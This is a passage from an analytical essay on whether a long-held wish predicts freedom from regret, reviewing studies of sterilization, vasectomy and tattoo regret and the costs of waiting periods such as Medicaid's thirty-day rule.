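Repeated statements from Ruth are better evidence than a single one, as long as she could easily have given a different answer each time. *The spatial distribution of the U.S. childfree population* treats being childfree as a "momentary status", and one statement shows only what that status was on one day. Several consistent statements are less likely to be due to chance. Hill and Kriesi's estimates for opinions on speed limits imply that about 11% of the people who wavered at random would have stayed on the same side in all four interviews. People with real opinions were more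 numerous and always stayed on one side, so they made up about 92% of those who did so. But statements to her mother at ten family dinners are weaker evidence than four statements to people with no stake in the answer, because Ruth may repeat herself at home just to avoid an argument.

One contrary answer need not outweigh a long record of wanting something. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) describe an analysis of 183 questions from American surveys in which the same people were interviewed several times between 2006 and 2014. If people had changed their minds, their most recent answer should predict the next one better than an older answer would. If their answers only varied around a settled view, both should predict it equally well. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of real change, and most of the others showed only weak signs. A passing doubt may therefore mean little, but a year of hoping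 for a baby with a boyfriend is harder to dismiss, because its cause could recur. A helper can ask Ruth whether her feelings are mixed, as well as how certain she is. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, note that ambivalence also helps predict whether an opinion will last.

Steps that require money or sacrifice are even stronger evidence, because people are less inclined to take them for something they only half want. Ruth might have paid for two consultations, or ended a happy relationship because her partner wanted children. A helper has to judge any expense against her means, since a fee that one person hardly notices may be more than someone just as certain can afford. Whether anyone should create obstacles to obtain this kind of evidence is a separate question.

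The best evidence that a wish is settled is that it has survived something that often changes such wishes. Suppose that 90% of settled people, but only 30% of unsettled people, would still want no children after a serious relationship with a partner who wanted them. Still wanting no children after one such relationship would then be about as strong evidence as a five-year record. But if the relationship took up three of Ruth's twelve years, a helper who counts it as evidence shouldn't also count those three years in full.

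A wish that someone held before, during and after a depression probably doesn't depend on her mood. If it began during a depression that hasn't ended, it may disappear when she recovers. Strong contrary advice is a good test of a wish only if the person listened to it. If Ruth can explain why a surgeon recommended an IUD and still wants the operation, she has kept her wish after taking in new information. Someone who ignores all advice may keep her wish just as long, but that doesn't show that she has chosen well.

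These differences explain why ten years from age 12 to 22 may be weaker evidence than five years from 30 to 35. On the invented rates, a woman of 22 with a ten-year record has a 71% chance of still wanting no children at 45, and a woman of 35 with a five-year record has a 70% chance. The chances are nearly equal because the older woman has only ten years left to change her mind, while the younger woman has 23. The older woman's preference is also more likely to have been tested, because few people between 12 and 22 have had a partner who wanted a baby, enough money to raise one, or several friends with children, while many people between 30 and 35 have had all three.

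The woman of 22 also has not yet reached her late twenties, when Albertini and Brini's respondents switched most often. Even the women in Özoruç and colleagues' childfree group were divided between "yes", "no" and "I don't know" at 18, and most did not settle on "no" until their mid-twenties. Ruth's record runs from 15 to 27, so a helper should give its last few years more weight than its first few.

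### Causes of change that have not happened yet

Even the best record is evidence only of how someone has responded to things that have already happened to her. The two-type model leaves out this limit because it assumes that settled people always change their minds at 1% a year. If their rate instead jumped to 10% at age 33, perhaps because their friends start having children then, Ruth's chance of keeping her wish from 27 to 37 would be 58% rather than 85%, although her record would be the same. Vaupel and Yashin show that a group's rate of change can even fall for a while when every member's own rate is rising.

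Short studies can miss such causes too. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that researchers using short panels have concluded that lasting changes in attitudes and values are rare after early life, while longer panels have shown changes after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* finds that change within people is common but generally small across 609 survey questions in five countries. But Ruth's helper is worried about one particular change, and an average over hundreds of questions is weak evidence about it. The operation itself might change what she wants, and she can't have a record of living with it beforehand.

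Someone who has wanted no children for twelve years, but has been single throughout, has a gap of this kind in her record. In most of the European countries that *The Influence of Partnership Status on Fertility Intentions* covers, childless people with partners were more likely than single people to intend to have children. In Michigan, Neal and Neal found that 31% of adults who had always been single were childfree, compared with 17% of those who had ever had a partner. These differences may exaggerate the effect of finding a partner, because people who want no children may be less interested in marrying.

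Suppose, though, that half of the single people who want no children would keep that wish with any partner, and that the other half would have a 60% chance of dropping it if they fell in love with someone who wanted children. While they are single, both groups are equally likely to keep the wish, so the length of time they have held it doesn't show which group they belong to. The chance that someone would keep the wish with a partner who wanted children is 70%, whether they have held it for one year while single or for twelve. If they have already kept it with one such partner, the chance that they would keep it with another is 83%. A single woman's record is still good evidence of what she will want if she stays single, which she may intend to do, so these figures don't justify telling her to find a boyfriend before she sees a surgeon.

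A wish can also last because nobody has ever questioned it. A woman might decide at 15 to have no children because she thinks she would pass on her mother's illness. At 27 she takes a genetic test, learns that she doesn't carry the gene, and within a month wants a baby. Nobody could have predicted this from her twelve-year record, because nothing in those years had tested the belief behind her wish. A helper can fill this gap far more easily than the gap in the single woman's record, by asking for the person's reasons, checking the facts and making the best case for the other side before the person does anything irreversible. The wish may well survive all of that. Many people who want children have never had to defend that wish either, and few of their friends would call it fragile.

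## How often people regret sterilization and tattoos

Premise 3 of the stability argument is that a person will not regret acting on a wish that continues afterward. Ideally, researchers would test this by following people for years after an irreversible decision and recording both whether their wish had lasted and whether they regretted acting on it. Most have recorded only the regret. A helper can still use their figures to estimate how much regret to expect from people like Ruth and Owen, and some of the details show that regret doesn't always come from a change of mind.

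### What counts as regret

The best-known study of regret after sterilization followed 11,232 American women who had the operation between 1978 and 1987, when they were 18 to 44. The rates varied widely by measure. Interviewers asked each woman whether she still thought sterilization had been a good choice for her (*Young age a factor in sterilization regret*, Contraceptive Technology Update, 1999). About 13% said no, according to the physician Rebecca Allen. *Requesting information about and obtaining reversal after tubal sterilization* (Schmidt et al., 2000) found that 14.3% asked for information about a reversal within 14 years, but only 1.1% had one.

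Only the question about whether sterilization was a good choice measures decision regret. A woman may ask about a reversal because her new husband wants children, and still think that she chose well at the time. Almost half of the younger women who expressed regret also asked about a reversal. If the same was true of the older women, more than half of all the women who asked about a reversal never called the operation a bad choice. Counting actual reversals can instead understate regret, because it leaves out women who regret the operation but can't afford more surgery.

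How regret is measured also affects how risky it looks to be sterilized young. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (Curtis, Mohllajee and Peterson, 2005) reviewed 19 articles. Women who had the operation at 30 or younger were about twice as likely as older women to express regret, but 3.5 to 18 times as likely to ask about a reversal, and about eight times as likely to have one or to be assessed for IVF. A woman who regrets an operation she had at 25 may have many more fertile years left in which to use a reversal than a woman who had hers at 40, so comparing reversals may exaggerate the difference in regret.

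Rates also depend on how long after the operation researchers ask. In *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), which covers 5,022 of the same American women, 2.0% regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. In a later analysis by Jamieson and colleagues (2002), as summarized by the Guttmacher Institute, 7% of women expressed regret within five years. A survey done soon after the operation will miss most of the regret. However, the five-year and fourteen-year rates count everyone who ever expressed regret, so this kind of rate can only rise over time, even if a woman who called the operation a mistake in year three calls it a good choice in year ten.

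### Age and time since the last birth

Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues (1999), in *Poststerilization regret*, reported the fourteen-year results. Among women who were 30 or younger at the operation, 20.3% expressed regret, compared with 5.9% of older women. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, the younger women were about twice as likely to express regret, rather than more than three times. Among the younger women, regret also varied with how recently they had given birth:

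| Situation at the operation, women aged 30 or younger | Regret within 14 years |
|---|---|
| Just after a vaginal birth | 23.7% |
| Just after a cesarean | 20.3% |
| Youngest child born within the past year | 22.3% |
| 2–3 years since the last birth | 16.2% |
| 4–7 years | 11.3% |
| 8 years or more | 8.3% |
| No births | 6.3% |

These figures seem to support the stability argument. A woman whose youngest child is eight has had eight years to want another baby and hasn't had one. If time since the last birth approximates how long a woman has wanted no more children, regret falls by nearly two-thirds as that time increases.

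But time since the last birth also reflects age. Most women in the eight-year group were probably close to 30, while those with newborns could be much younger. Women who have just given birth are also deciding while tired, in the hospital, and sometimes under pressure. Neuhaus and Bolte (1995), in *Prognostic factors for preoperative consultation of women desiring sterilization*, questioned 37 women who wanted a reversal and found that those sterilized straight after a birth or an abortion were in a worse psychological state afterward than those who had the operation between pregnancies. Time since the last birth also doesn't measure how long a woman has wanted no more children, because she may have spent most of the eight years undecided or without a partner.

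Ruth is most like the women with no births. A surgeon who warns her that one in five women her age regret the operation is quoting a rate that comes mostly from mothers. The rate for women without births was 6.3% (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 9.4%). The fourteen-year follow-up would take Ruth to 41, past most of the years when she might want a baby.

These women may have been unusually sure, though. Parker, Bryant and Morse's *Sterilization in the childfree population* describes a rule of thumb from the 1970s under which gynecologists multiplied a woman's age by her number of children and considered sterilization appropriate only if the result was at least 120. A woman of 30 needed four children, and a childless woman scored zero at any age. If her doctor still followed the rule, a childless woman had to argue for an exception, and women with doubts were less likely to try.

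The evidence from requests for reversal is also less favorable to Ruth. Schmidt and colleagues found that whether a woman asked about a reversal did not depend on how many living children she had, but depended strongly on her age. Of the women who had the operation at 18 to 24, 40.4% later asked. Ruth is just past that age group, but the figure is a reason not to treat 6.3% as settled.

### Newer surveys

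In *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, Danvers and Evans (2022) used a 2015–2019 national survey that included 1,549 women who had been sterilized. They counted a woman as regretting sterilization if she had had it reversed or said she would "definitely" want it reversed if that could be done safely. By this measure, 10.2% regretted it, including 12.6% of those sterilized at 21 to 30 and 6.7% of those sterilized later. After adjusting for other factors, they found that only a woman's age at the interview was significantly related to regret. The odds were 12% lower for each additional year of age.

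*Age and Risk of Sterilization Regret* (2022) found that regret rose until age 35 and then fell steadily until 45, whatever the woman's age at the operation. The article contrasts this with the older study, in which regret grew with time. Much of that contrast arises because the older study's rate counts everyone who has ever expressed regret, so it would rise even if most of them later felt better. Both studies would fit a pattern in which some women regret the operation in their mid-thirties and stop regretting it by 45. But the newer survey covered different women at each age, so it can't show that any one woman's regret faded. Fading regret would also be only partly reassuring, since some women may stop wanting a reversal just because they have become too old to conceive.

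Chiang and colleagues extended the analysis to 2022–2023 and found that 21.3% of sterilized women definitely or probably wanted a reversal, down from 26.8% in 2006–2010. In 2022–2023, 13.5% definitely wanted one. The decline may not reflect less regret. Chiang and colleagues point out that some women may say no to a reversal because they know that surgeons can't restore tubes they have removed, or because IVF offers another way to have a child. As more surgeons remove the tubes rather than tie them, questions about reversal will become a worse measure of regret. If Ruth had her tubes removed, she could bitterly regret the operation and still answer "no" because it can't be reversed.

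Rodowa, Waddington and Pudwell (2024), whose Canadian survey Allen summarizes, avoided this problem by asking people directly. Of 844 people who had been sterilized, 15.9% agreed or strongly agreed that they regretted the choice. The average score on a regret scale from 0 to 100 was 19.3. Regret was higher among those who were sterilized younger or just after a birth, and among those who had since entered a new relationship. The researchers recruited through social media, so people with strong feelings either way may have been more likely to respond.

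All of these rates include both people who understood the operation and people who didn't. Chiang and colleagues cite one study in which 34% of those who had reviewed the official US consent form still thought the surgery was reversible, and report that 28.6% of the patients in the Canadian survey had not discussed alternatives with their clinician. Ruth already knows that nobody can put her tubes back, and if her assistant has helped her properly, she has also compared the operation with an IUD. Her risk of regret is probably lower than that of an otherwise similar woman who thinks the surgery is reversible and hasn't considered alternatives.

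### People who have never had children

Chiang and colleagues seem to contradict the older study on women without births. In their data from 2006–2019, women without births had about nine times the odds of wanting a reversal that women with one or two births had. If a quarter of mothers wanted a reversal, then roughly seven in ten women without births did. Compared with a regret rate of 6.3%, this would be alarming for Ruth.

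The evidence on women without births comes from very few people. They made up 0.87% of the 3,344 women in that analysis, or about thirty women if the survey's weighting made little difference. In 2022–2023 they made up 0.26% of 391 women, or about one woman.

The thirty women may also have been unusual. Chiang and colleagues merged the survey's records of women with its records of pregnancies. Their sample includes 3,511 women from the 2015–2017 round, although *Age and Risk of Sterilization Regret* reports that 5,554 were interviewed. The most likely explanation is that the merger dropped women who had never been pregnant. If so, every woman left in the sample who had not given birth had been through a pregnancy that ended some other way, and some of them may have badly wanted a child. Women who had never been pregnant and never wanted to be would be missing. The older figure of 6.3% is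 therefore a better guide to Ruth's case, even though it describes women who had the operation about forty years ago.

A much smaller study from that period, *Elective sterilization in childless women* (1980), followed up 35 women and did not find a significantly higher rate of regret than other studies had found among mothers. Unhappiness about being sterile was unrelated to the woman's age when she asked for the operation. A sample this small could have revealed only a very large difference.

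Parker and colleagues found almost no regret in a survey of 403 American adults without biological children who had sought or were seeking sterilization. Of the 149 sterilized participants who answered the questions about regret, 98% said they had never regretted the operation and none had considered a reversal. Healio's *Few adults without biological children regret decision for permanent contraception* (2024) describes the published version, in which 99% strongly agreed that it had been the right decision.

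The researchers advertised on Reddit, TikTok and other social media. Reddit has a childfree forum with 1.5 million members, but a woman who had her tubes removed at 26 and wanted a baby at 34 would have little reason to keep reading it. If she had a baby through IVF, the survey would have excluded her for having a biological child. The same survivorship bias affected Neal and Neal's surveys of childfree adults. Most participants were also under 30, so those who will regret the operation may not regret it yet. Of those who had a procedure, 78% had their tubes removed, which can't be reversed, so it is unsurprising that nobody was considering a reversal. Bryant told Healio that regret is very low among people who are "highly motivated" to seek the operation, and called for longer studies of a more representative group.

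The survey does refute the idea that childless people generally regret sterilization soon afterward. It can't tell Ruth how she will feel at 37.

### Vasectomy and whose idea it was

Jamieson and colleagues compared 3,672 women who had been sterilized with 525 women whose husbands had had a vasectomy. Within five years, 7% of the sterilized women and 6% of the wives expressed regret, a difference that was not statistically significant. The wives had not had surgery, so surgical pain or complications of their own cannot explain their regret. The similar rates suggest that much of the regret in both groups was about losing the ability to have children with their partner, although the groups also differed in that the wives were older and all married.

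Men's own regret may be lower still. In *A few minutes of surgery for a lifetime of regret?*, Galano, Tillou and colleagues (2026) telephoned 274 men who had had a vasectomy at a French hospital, half of them at least 38 months earlier. Six (2.2%) regretted it. Other studies more often find 6–7%, and the researchers suggest that France's legal controls, which delay the operation by months, had already discouraged men who were unsure. None of the 13 childless men regretted it, but that is weak evidence that such men rarely do. Even if one in five childless men came to regret a vasectomy, about one in eighteen groups of 13 would include no one who did.

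Regret differed clearly only by who had first suggested the vasectomy. Of the 65 men whose partners had suggested it, four regretted it (6%), compared with two of the other 209 (1%). Six cases are too few to be conclusive, but studies of women found a similar pattern. In Jamieson and colleagues' study, women whose husbands or partners had favored sterilization more strongly than they had were 2.7 times as likely to express regret as women in couples who felt alike. Conflict in the relationship before the operation raised the risk by a similar amount. In the Canadian survey, regret was higher when a partner or a clinician had mainly made the decision.

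A helper can therefore learn something useful by asking Ruth whose idea the operation was. If she has wanted it for twelve years and her boyfriend dislikes the idea, she is in a group less likely to regret it than women who agreed last month to please their husbands. The long record helps partly because it shows that she wanted the operation before she and her boyfriend were together.

A change of partner after the operation can also lead to regret. Four of the six French men regretted their vasectomies because they had changed partners, and 20 of the 37 women Neuhaus and Bolte questioned gave a new relationship as their main reason for wanting a reversal. Neuhaus and Bolte began with women who wanted a reversal, so their study doesn't measure what share of women with new partners come to want one. But their finding is consistent with the European panel in which people who had found a new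 partner often began to intend to have a child.

### Tattoos

Tattoo regret is common, but the usual figures overstate Owen's risk. Pew Research Center's *32% of Americans have a tattoo* (2023) reports that 24% of tattooed American adults regret one or more of their tattoos. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 130 Final Topline* (2023) shows that the survey asked whether people "ever regret" getting any of their tattoos, so someone who loves four tattoos and occasionally regrets a fifth should answer yes.

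*Think Before You Ink* (Morlock and Morlock, 2023) reports a lower rate from a 2017 survey, in which 18.2% of 1,072 tattooed adults regretted at least one tattoo. Respondents had 3.6 tattoos on average, so if everyone with regrets regretted only one, about 5% of the tattoos were regretted. The true share is higher because some people regret several, but the risk for the single tattoo Owen wants is probably well below 18%.

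Morlock and Morlock also estimated how various circumstances changed the odds of regret:

| Circumstance | Odds of regret multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Got a tattoo because of peer pressure | 3.0 |
| Was drunk or high at the time | 3.0 |
| Has a tattoo on the head or neck | 2.1 |
| Has a tattoo on the hands, wrists or fingers | 2.0 |
| Had a reaction such as itching, pain or infection | 1.4 |
| Got a tattoo in remembrance | 0.7 |

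Tripling the odds of regret raises an 18% chance to about 40%. Owen is sober, the design is his own, and he wants it on his forearm. If he wants it in memory of someone, his risk is lower still. An assistant could check all of this in a few questions without asking how long he has wanted a tattoo.

Morlock and Morlock's model suggests that keeping a tattoo longer barely changes the odds of regretting it, although they warn that regret becomes more likely with time. Each extra year since the first tattoo multiplied the odds of regret by 1.08, but each extra year of age multiplied them by 0.93. These effects almost exactly cancel as time passes, because a person who keeps a tattoo for another year also gets a year older. But of two people who got their first tattoos ten years ago, the one who was older at the time is less likely to have regrets. The average age at first tattoo was 22.6, so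 Owen would be starting later than most at 27.

Wanting to change a tattoo is a poor measure of regret. In the same survey, 52.1% of tattooed people were interested in removing, covering or revising one, nearly three times the share who regretted any. Someone may want to add color to a tattoo because he likes it. Regret rates also vary greatly between the groups surveyed. In *Tattoo Regret, Complications, and Removal*, a study of 181 tattooed people in Saudi Arabia, 58% regretted their tattoos and 66.3% wanted at least one removed. Nearly all were women, and over half had tattooed eyebrows, so these rates are little help in predicting whether a man planning a forearm tattoo would regret it.

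### Whether a longer-held wish leads to less regret

The stability argument implies that people who have wanted something for longer before doing it will regret it less. No study appears to have tested this for women's sterilization by recording how long each woman had wanted the procedure and then checking whether she later regretted it. The closest substitute is data on regret by time since the last birth, but differences in those rates could also reflect age or the strain of having a newborn, rather than how settled the wish was.

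Men in the French vasectomy study reported how long they had thought about the operation before their first consultation. The median was the same for men who regretted the operation and men who didn't. This is very weak evidence against the idea that longer thought protects people from regret, because with only six men in the regret group, the study could have missed a large effect. The men also recalled this period by phone, often years later, and a man may decide that his family is complete long before he considers surgery.

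In *Experiences with the definitive contraception*, Neuhaus and colleagues (1995) found that 94% of 96 women who had been sterilized in Cologne fully agreed with their earlier decision, but they still stress the importance of taking long enough to decide. They compared these women with others who wanted a reversal, on factors such as age, motives, relationships and medical advice. Their recommendation makes sense if a longer process gives a woman time to get good advice and resist pressure. But then the length matters only because it helps her do these things, and Ruth might manage both in a month.

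Miller and Shain (1985), in *Married women and contraceptive sterilization*, interviewed 255 women who were about to have their tubes tied, and 167 whose husbands were about to have a vasectomy, to find out what made some of them ambivalent. A better study could ask people at the same stage when they first wanted no more children and whether they had ever wavered, then interview them again ten years later.

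The evidence on tattoos has a similar gap. PsyPost's *People with tattoos tend to place more emphasis on the present* describes research that recorded how long people had contemplated their first tattoo. Tattooed people were generally more impulsive and short-sighted than others, however long they had contemplated it. This doesn't establish whether people who wait longer regret their tattoos less. Someone who tells Owen that three weeks is too short has no evidence that three months would be better. Waiting might still help him notice a flaw in the design, but showing it to a friend might do the same.

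### Regret without a change of mind

People can regret an irreversible decision even when the preference behind it has lasted. Suppose Owen gets a tattoo of his grandmother's name on his forearm, and the tattooist misspells it. Owen still wants her name there, but he bitterly regrets going to that studio. The French study includes a similar medical case, in which a man regretted his vasectomy because it left him with chronic pain.

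The Canadian survey suggests that such cases are not rare. About 134 of the 844 participants regretted their operation, but only 88 said they would like to have children, or more children. Even if all 88 had regrets, at least 46 people regretted the operation without wanting a child. That is about a third of those with regrets, and 6% of everyone who did not want a child. The example in the first section assumed that 5% of people whose wish lasts would regret acting on it, which may have been slightly low. Some of the 46 may have wanted a child earlier but no longer did when surveyed, since most participants were at least 46 years old. Others may have had complications, or felt that someone else had made the decision for them.

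People can also change their minds without regret. One of the French men had his vasectomy reversed because he wanted another child, and intended to have a second vasectomy afterward. The researchers did not count him among those with regrets, and he apparently thought the first operation was right for him at the time. National figures in AUANews' *National Outcomes of Vasectomy in Men Without Children* suggest that many American men also want children after a vasectomy, but few have it reversed. About 19% of men who had a vasectomy while childless wanted children, and almost the same share of fathers of two or more wanted another, but no more than 2% of any group had a reversal.

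Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that a lasting wish rules out regret. A weaker version, that people whose wish lasts seldom regret acting on it, fits the evidence reasonably well. Under this version, a helper can do more than estimate whether the wish will last. Ruth's assistant can reduce her risk of regret by finding a surgeon with a good record and making sure she has compared the operation with an IUD, and Owen's assistant can reduce his by checking the spelling of his tattoo.

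## What waiting and refusal cost

A helper who worries about regret can also ask Ruth to come back in a year. If she still wants the operation then, she can have it, and if she has changed her mind, she will be glad she waited. Premise 4 of the stability argument is that a caring helper has no reason to withhold help if regret is unlikely. But if waiting does almost no harm, even a small risk of regret might justify a delay. That depends on how much regret a wait prevents and what happens to people in the meantime.

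### When waiting is worth something

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why someone who expects to learn more should be especially careful about an irreversible choice. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build on a wild valley now or wait ten years. If it builds now, it can't go back if it learns that the valley was worth more wild, but if it waits, it can still build later. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value, because the government can still act on what it learns. This value exists even for people who don't mind taking risks.

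The same reasoning gives a rough test for Ruth. Waiting is worthwhile if:

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that she would regret the operation, and q is the chance that, if so, she would change her mind during the wait. L is how much worse a regretted operation would be than no operation, and c is the harm from waiting.

The permanence of the operation makes L large but has no effect on q. If Ruth would learn nothing during the year, waiting would not help her, however permanent the surgery is. At the invented rates used earlier for settled and unsettled people, only 2.4% of those who have held a wish for twelve years drop it in the next year. A one-year wait would catch only about a sixth of the people with Ruth's record who will change their minds within ten years. People also can't learn by waiting what they could learn only by having the operation.

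Owen would probably learn more by wearing his design as a temporary tattoo for two weeks than by waiting three months.

The loss to Ruth if she becomes pregnant while she waits, c, depends partly on where she lives. *Changes in Postpartum Permanent Contraception Decision-Making* (Young, 2025) describes interviews with American patients after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Several said that limited access to abortion, or fear for their health in another pregnancy, had influenced their decision to seek sterilization. For them, c is higher than it would have been a few years earlier.

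### A one-year wait for 100 people

Suppose 100 people apply for an operation that 12 of them would regret. The clinic makes everyone wait a year, and 3 of the 12 change their minds and withdraw. The other 9 go ahead and regret it, and the 88 who would not regret it have their operations a year late. The clinic has imposed 100 person-years of delay to prevent 3 regrets, or about 33 person-years for each. In the formula, p is 12% and q is 25%, so the wait is worthwhile only if a regretted operation is more than 33 times as bad as a year of waiting.

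A woman who regrets her sterilization at 35 may regret it for decades, while waiting a year on a pill that suits her may be no hardship. For a woman who has had bad side effects from every contraceptive she has tried, the same year could be miserable. The clinic's rule treats both women alike, although each could tell the clinic how contraceptives affect her.

The right length for a waiting period depends on when people change their minds. If the 3 withdrawals are spread evenly over the year, a one-month wait causes a twelfth of the delay of a one-year wait and prevents a twelfth as many regrets, so the delay per regret avoided is the same. But if 2 of the 3 people withdraw in the first month, that month causes only about 4 person-years of delay per regret avoided, and the remaining eleven months add 92 person-years to avoid the last one.

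The example also favors waiting periods by assuming that everyone who withdraws would have regretted the operation. Some real applicants drop out because they lose their insurance or can't get time off work. If 5 of the 88 gave up for such reasons, the rule would prevent 3 cases of wrongful help and cause 5 of wrongful refusal.

### Medicaid's thirty days

Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, requires a waiting period before sterilization. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* (2010), federal money pays for the operation only if the patient was at least 21 when she consented and 30 to 180 days have passed since then. If the patient gives birth prematurely or has emergency abdominal surgery, 72 hours are enough, though a woman who gives birth early must have signed the consent form at least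 30 days before her due date. A parallel rule for other federally funded programs has the same time limits and was still in the Code in June 2026. Nevada Medicaid's *Federal Consent for Sterilization (Form HHS-687) Updates and Requirements* (2026) warns doctors that the state will deny claims made on expired versions of the consent form.

The rule measures the time since a signature, which is a poor guide to how long someone has held a preference. If Ruth were on Medicaid, her twelve years would not count, and she would wait as long as someone who had first thought of the operation that morning. If her surgeon had no opening for seven months, her consent would expire, and she would have to sign and wait again, even though she would have wanted the operation for longer by then. A helper can at least make the wait less of a burden by telling her about the form at once. Signing doesn't oblige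 her to go ahead, so the thirty days can run while she is still comparing the operation with an IUD.

The government introduced the rule to stop doctors from sterilizing poor women without their consent. The wait was 72 hours in 1976 and became 30 days in 1978, according to a presentation from the National Association of Women Judges. No study seems to have shown that a 30-day wait reveals doubts that a three-day wait would miss. In *Updated recommendations for updating the federal sterilization consent policy and process* (2023), the Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access, an American advocacy group, asked the government to go back to 72 hours. It argued that a wait alone does not guarantee informed consent, and that the rule burdens Medicaid patients but not those with private insurance.

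The wait does seem to inform some people. Hartheimer, Bullington and colleagues, in *Postpartum Patient Perspectives on the US Medicaid Waiting Period for Permanent Contraception*, interviewed 56 women who had wanted sterilization after giving birth and were subject to the rule or to a similar Californian one. One had not taken the operation very seriously because her mother had had it. The thirty days made her think she should, and she decided against it. Others learned little. Eight first heard of the waiting period from the interviewer, a few believed it was a deadline, and three assumed it gave Medicaid or the hospital time to prepare.

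Of the 56 women, 15 had changed their minds about the operation. None of the 12 who disliked the waiting period had changed their minds, while many of the 13 who liked it had. But a woman who has decided against surgery has good reason to approve of a delay, and one who wanted it has good reason to resent having to wait, so this pattern doesn't establish that the wait worked for the women who needed it. Some of those who changed their minds might also have done so without the rule. A few women thought that the wait had caused doubts rather than revealed them. One said that the longer a woman waits, the more doubt can set in that she would not otherwise have had. A person who withdraws because of such doubts may not have avoided a regret.

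The evidence that the rule blocks people is also mixed. *Medicaid and Fulfillment of Postpartum Permanent Contraception Requests* (2023) followed 3,013 patients at four American hospitals who planned to be sterilized after giving birth. Before leaving the hospital, 70.8% of those with private insurance had the operation, compared with 52.8% of those on Medicaid. Yet 42.2% of the Medicaid patients who did not have the operation had a valid form when they gave birth, so something else must have stopped them.

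West Virginia allows a more direct test because in July 2020 the state began to pay for operations that didn't meet the thirty-day rule. Dotson, Pleasants and colleagues (2025), in *Medicaid policy change and the association between insurance and postpartum permanent contraception*, compared patients at one hospital before and after the change. Among Medicaid patients who wanted the operation, 55.0% got it before going home in 2019 and 54.9% did in 2021. With only 423 patients, the study could have missed a modest improvement, and the pandemic may have hidden one. But the result suggests that abolishing the wait would not by itself get most of the remaining women their surgery.

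*Goals and Priorities of Community Members* (Arora, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study in which 85 low-income Michigan residents, whom the rule might affect, studied and debated the policy. They favored a shorter wait, or none, and the same rule for everyone, regardless of insurance.

### Waiting periods for assisted dying

Laws on assisted dying also make people wait, for a decision that is irreversible in every sense.

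| Law | Minimum wait | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2002 | One month after a written request, if the person is not expected to die soon | Whether the request lasts |
| Canada, as amended in 2021 | 90 days from the start of the first assessment, if natural death is not reasonably foreseeable | Time for assessment |
| California, as amended from 2022 | 48 hours between two spoken requests | Whether the person asks again |

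Belgium's rules come closest to testing whether a request persists. Besides the month's wait, the doctor must hold several conversations with the patient, spaced over a reasonable time, to make sure the request is lasting. Canada's ninety-day period is mainly for clinicians to investigate the person's condition and discuss ways to relieve the suffering. They can shorten it if the person is about to lose the capacity to consent.

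Nobody can interview people after an assisted death, so no government can set the length of the wait by measuring regret. The harm from waiting is easier to see. California used to require a fifteen-day wait, which in effect refused anyone with only a week to live, and supporters of changing the rule argued that many patients were dying before the wait ended. Canada dropped a ten-day wait for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. Belgium and Canada keep their long waits for people who may have years to live, which roughly matches the formula. These people have more to lose from a mistake and more time in which to change their minds, although a wait may also mean months more of suffering.

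### What happens to people who don't get the operation

In the best-known study of unfulfilled sterilization requests, *One-year follow-up of women with unfulfilled postpartum sterilization requests* (2010), Thurman and Janecek examined the records of women who gave birth at a Texas hospital. Of the 429 who asked to have their tubes tied after the birth, 133 did not have it done, and nearly half of these were pregnant again within a year. Pregnancy rates were much lower in two newer studies, *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* (Godcharles, Carney and colleagues, 2025) and *Future reproductive outcomes and contraceptive access in the first year postpartum* (Swartz, Truong and colleagues, 2025).

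| Study | Pregnant within a year: asked for sterilization but didn't get it | Pregnant within a year: didn't ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Thurman and Janecek, births in 2007–2008 | 46.7% | 22.3% |
| Godcharles and colleagues, births in 2016–2017 | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Swartz and colleagues, births in 2018 | 9.2% | 8.6% |

Godcharles and colleagues note that most of the Texas women were undocumented residents, whose access to health care was probably poor. In the health system that Swartz and colleagues studied, women who did not get the sterilization they requested were twice as likely as other patients to use a highly effective contraceptive afterward. The harm from an unfulfilled request therefore seems to depend heavily on the care the woman gets next.

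The newer figures are less reassuring than they may look. Women who missed out were hardly more likely to become pregnant than women who never asked, but the women who never asked presumably included some who wanted another baby soon. The women who missed out had asked never to be pregnant again, and the operation would have cut their risk to well under 1%. If the 100 applicants in the waiting example had a 9% chance of pregnancy during the year, the clinic would see about three pregnancies for every regret it prevented. Some of the pregnancies would be welcome, since a few of the women would have changed their minds. Ruth's own risk would be much lower on an IUD, but she would have to live with a device she doesn't want. These studies followed women who had just given birth, so the results may not apply to childless women whom surgeons turn away.

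In most such studies, the women who miss out include some who had already changed their minds. The COVID-19 pandemic created a cleaner test, because for three months in 2020 a hospital in the Bronx canceled postpartum tubal ligations for every woman who gave birth vaginally, however sure she was. Cosgriff, Plummer and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge*, traced 35 of the 45 women affected. Eighteen months later, 12 had had the operation, 17 were still waiting for it, and 6 no longer wanted it. So more than four in five had either had the operation or still wanted it. Six women had become pregnant, the same number as no longer wanted the operation. The six who no longer wanted it would not necessarily all have regretted having it.

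Seven women in the group had left the hospital with an IUD or a contraceptive implant. None of them became pregnant, but only one had had the operation. Some of the women with these devices told the researchers they felt safe enough to put off surgery. A reversible method can greatly reduce the harm of waiting for someone who tolerates it. One woman was uncomfortable with her implant and said it was what the staff thought was good for her.

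### Whether obstacles filter out doubt

Buturovic (2022), in *Voluntary sterilisation of young childless women*, argues that doctors can reasonably hesitate to perform serious elective surgery when a patient expresses fairly mild interest, and that the resulting obstacles usefully filter out women who are not seriously committed. She also thinks women benefit if men face less resistance when seeking sterilisation, because women already carry most of the burden of birth control.

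The filter argument has some support. Taking difficult steps toward an operation is good evidence of a settled wish, and obstacles make those steps harder. One woman whom Hartheimer and colleagues interviewed thought that anyone with an inkling of doubt would have given up at the hurdles. She was sure, so the process "just felt inconvenient", though it also made her feel that nobody trusted her to make a decision about her own health.

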